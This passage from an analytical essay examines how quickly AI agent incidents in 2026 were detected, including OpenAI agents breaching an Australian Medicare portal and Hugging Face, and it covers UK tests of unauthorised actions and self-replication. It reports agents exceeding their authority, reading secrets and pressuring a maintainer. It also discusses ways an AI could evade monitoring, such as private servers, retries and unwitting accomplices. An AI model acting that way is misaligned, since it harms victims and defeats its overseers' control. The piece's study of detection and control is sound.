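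The warning then went to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November, staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and began checking the claim on 14 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days. A minister said staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it tended to receive hoaxes, so even an accurate report from the company responsible could be mistaken for a false alarm.

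The portal had repeatedly rejected the agent's requests, so its records may have contained signs of the attack. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is investigating why its systems failed to detect the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

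In September, Google confirmed a similar incident, in which its Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, says this is considered the first known case of its kind, but at least one of Anthropic's incidents was earlier.

### The delay before anyone knew

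The delays vary widely, and the public often heard later than the developer did.

| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it, and how | Developer knew | Affected organisation knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, from its security records | 20 July | By 16 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, from a review of old runs | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, seen 11 September | 24 September |
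| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, from test transcripts | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Google's test | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |

Hugging Face discovered the attack within five days of its start, but OpenAI needed nine days to connect it with its own agents. The Medicare breach went undiscovered for up to 55 days, and OpenAI took another 29 to tell the government. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents went unnoticed for at least 85 days, mostly because Anthropic had not yet decided to search. The evidence was in its records throughout, and the company found all three incidents within about a day of starting to look.

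Searching old logs can be expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data with about 7,000 specialised chips. At that rate, a full year would cost about US$183 million. By the time of the hearing, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended.

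As with flagged DNA orders, a false alarm in a log review does little harm. If software checked two billion runs and wrongly flagged one in a million, staff would have 2,000 runs to examine and could pause any still in progress.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. They exposed some private data and credentials, but nobody is known to have died. Cyprus Mail lists several earlier Australian hacks, including the 2022 breach of the telephone company Optus, which affected 9.5 million customers. The AI incidents are therefore better evidence of how well organisations notice unauthorised actions than of how much damage a more capable system could do. An agent trying to improve its test score may also behave differently from one trying to cause lasting harm.

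The record is also far from complete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, preferably with independent researchers. Until they do, a company that searches carefully may appear more dangerous than one that never looks, just as a country that reports laboratory infections well may appear more dangerous than one that reports them poorly.

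### Tests at the UK AI Security Institute

In 122 test runs, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, recorded 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. One of the actions involved pressuring a person who maintains a piece of software.

A rate of 10 in 122 is about 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 15 per cent if the runs were independent. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. The two figures are not measures of the same thing, because Anthropic was looking for successful break-ins and the institute counted a wider range of actions. Neither figure measures how often an AI system does something similar in ordinary use.

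The institute has also tested AI systems for skills they would need to copy themselves without permission. This matters for monitoring because a copy running elsewhere might leave no logs with its developer. *RepliBench* (2025) divides the problem into four parts: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), acquiring money and computing power, installing the copy, and keeping it running.

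The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions. The models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. The institute later reported that the success rate on its replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

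These were laboratory tests of separate skills. Some used simplified security or stand-ins for real services, and no model had to complete the whole process while a company tried to stop it. Newer models may do considerably better than those tested in 2025.

As in Sandberg and Nelson's model, completing a whole chain of steps is much harder than completing any one of them. If copying itself took five independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, an AI system would succeed only about 8 per cent of the time. But software can easily try again, and ten independent attempts would give it a 55 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts also give observers more chances to notice. If they had a 10 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, they would notice at least one of the ten about 65 per cent of the time.

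### Watching computing power

Chokepoint monitoring of computing power works best against the training of large new models. Barnett and Scher think rival countries can probably see much of each other's AI projects now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. A site that houses these chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity and cooling, and only a few companies make the best chips. Barnett and Scher warn that this visibility could disappear.

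Barnett and Scher favour building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments would need to know where the important chips were and what people were using them for. They list as open questions how much computing power would need monitoring after a halt, and how inspectors could check that nobody was using known chips to break it.

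Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Two common approximations show why:

Training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Calculations to write one token ≈ 2 × parameters

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on 20 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) requires about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. If each chip can sustain 400 trillion calculations a second, a developer would need about 3,900 chips for 90 days. A single server with eight such chips could probably hold and run the finished model.

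At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the training site would draw nearly 6 megawatts and the server 12 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles. Satellites and electricity companies could notice the training site, but the server would fit in a spare room. Leading models may be much bigger than this example, so the real figures could differ greatly, but training a model would still draw far more power than running it.

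If the server could run 32 agents at once, an attack involving 700 agents, as at Hugging Face, would need 22 servers with 176 chips in total. That is still less than a twentieth of the chips used for training, and an attacker could spread them across several cloud companies. Cloud companies could check who rents large numbers of chips, much as DNA suppliers check their customers, but this would not cover someone who already owned the hardware.

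When Hugging Face investigated the attack, commercial models refused to analyse it because their safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from attackers. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, so no outside AI provider received a record of the work. A criminal could avoid leaving such a record in the same way.

Measuring computing power would also have done little to prevent the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents were running on OpenAI's computers in a test the company had approved, so a meter would have shown only the heavy chip use that everybody expected. To recognise the attack, an inspector would have had to read the developer's logs of what the agents were doing.

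### The people around an AI system

A defender of population monitoring can point out that AI systems still depend on people, who normally start the program, pay for the computers and keep them running. If an employee steals a model or a criminal runs one, cameras and screen recordings could reveal that person's plans.

ai-era.pages.dev's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, an anonymous online wiki, describes a possible example. It says that one person used two AI services against nine Mexican government targets for about seven weeks. The security company Gambit Security disclosed the campaign after recovering some of the attacker's materials. An anonymous account is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, a High-tech Panopticon would have had weeks in which to notice the operator.

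Monitoring people could also help if an AI system needed human accomplices. Software cannot collect a parcel or work at a laboratory bench without a person or a robot. If an AI system hired someone for this work, the plot would slow to human speed and leave some of the same traces as a lone attacker's. This may be the strongest argument for monitoring people as a defence against autonomous AI, because a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale could well require physical work.

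The accomplices might not realise they were part of a plot. An AI system could hire one person to rent a room, another to receive equipment and a third to deliver it. Each would see only one ordinary step, like the insurer and the petrol station in the example of the arsonist shopkeeper. Cameras could record all three people, but software would have to connect their jobs before anyone knew about the plot. A person under open pressure, like the maintainer in the British tests, would have a clearer reason to report what was happening.

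### Too fast for an officer?

Some attacks may need no human help once they begin. At Hugging Face, agents that could run commands on one machine gained high-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours, during a weekend. The harmful package in Anthropic's test was available for about an hour. An officer who began by questioning the engineers would have lost much of that time.

Even with a dedicated security team, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the test after receiving an alert on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began the shutdown at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. They also completed their assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

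Suppose responders take six hours on average and their response times follow an exponential distribution, so most responses are quicker than average but a few are much slower. They would act in time against about 89 per cent of attacks that took 13 hours, but only about 15 per cent of those that took one hour. To act in time against 89 per cent of the one-hour attacks, they would have to cut their average response time to about 28 minutes.

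Software could stop another program much faster than that if somebody had authorised it to. OpenAI plans to define which behaviour requires staff to raise an alarm and who may shut down a test. Such rules might have changed the decision on 27 June, when the company still had two weeks. They would not help with a copied model on a private server, where the first person to notice an attack might be its victim.
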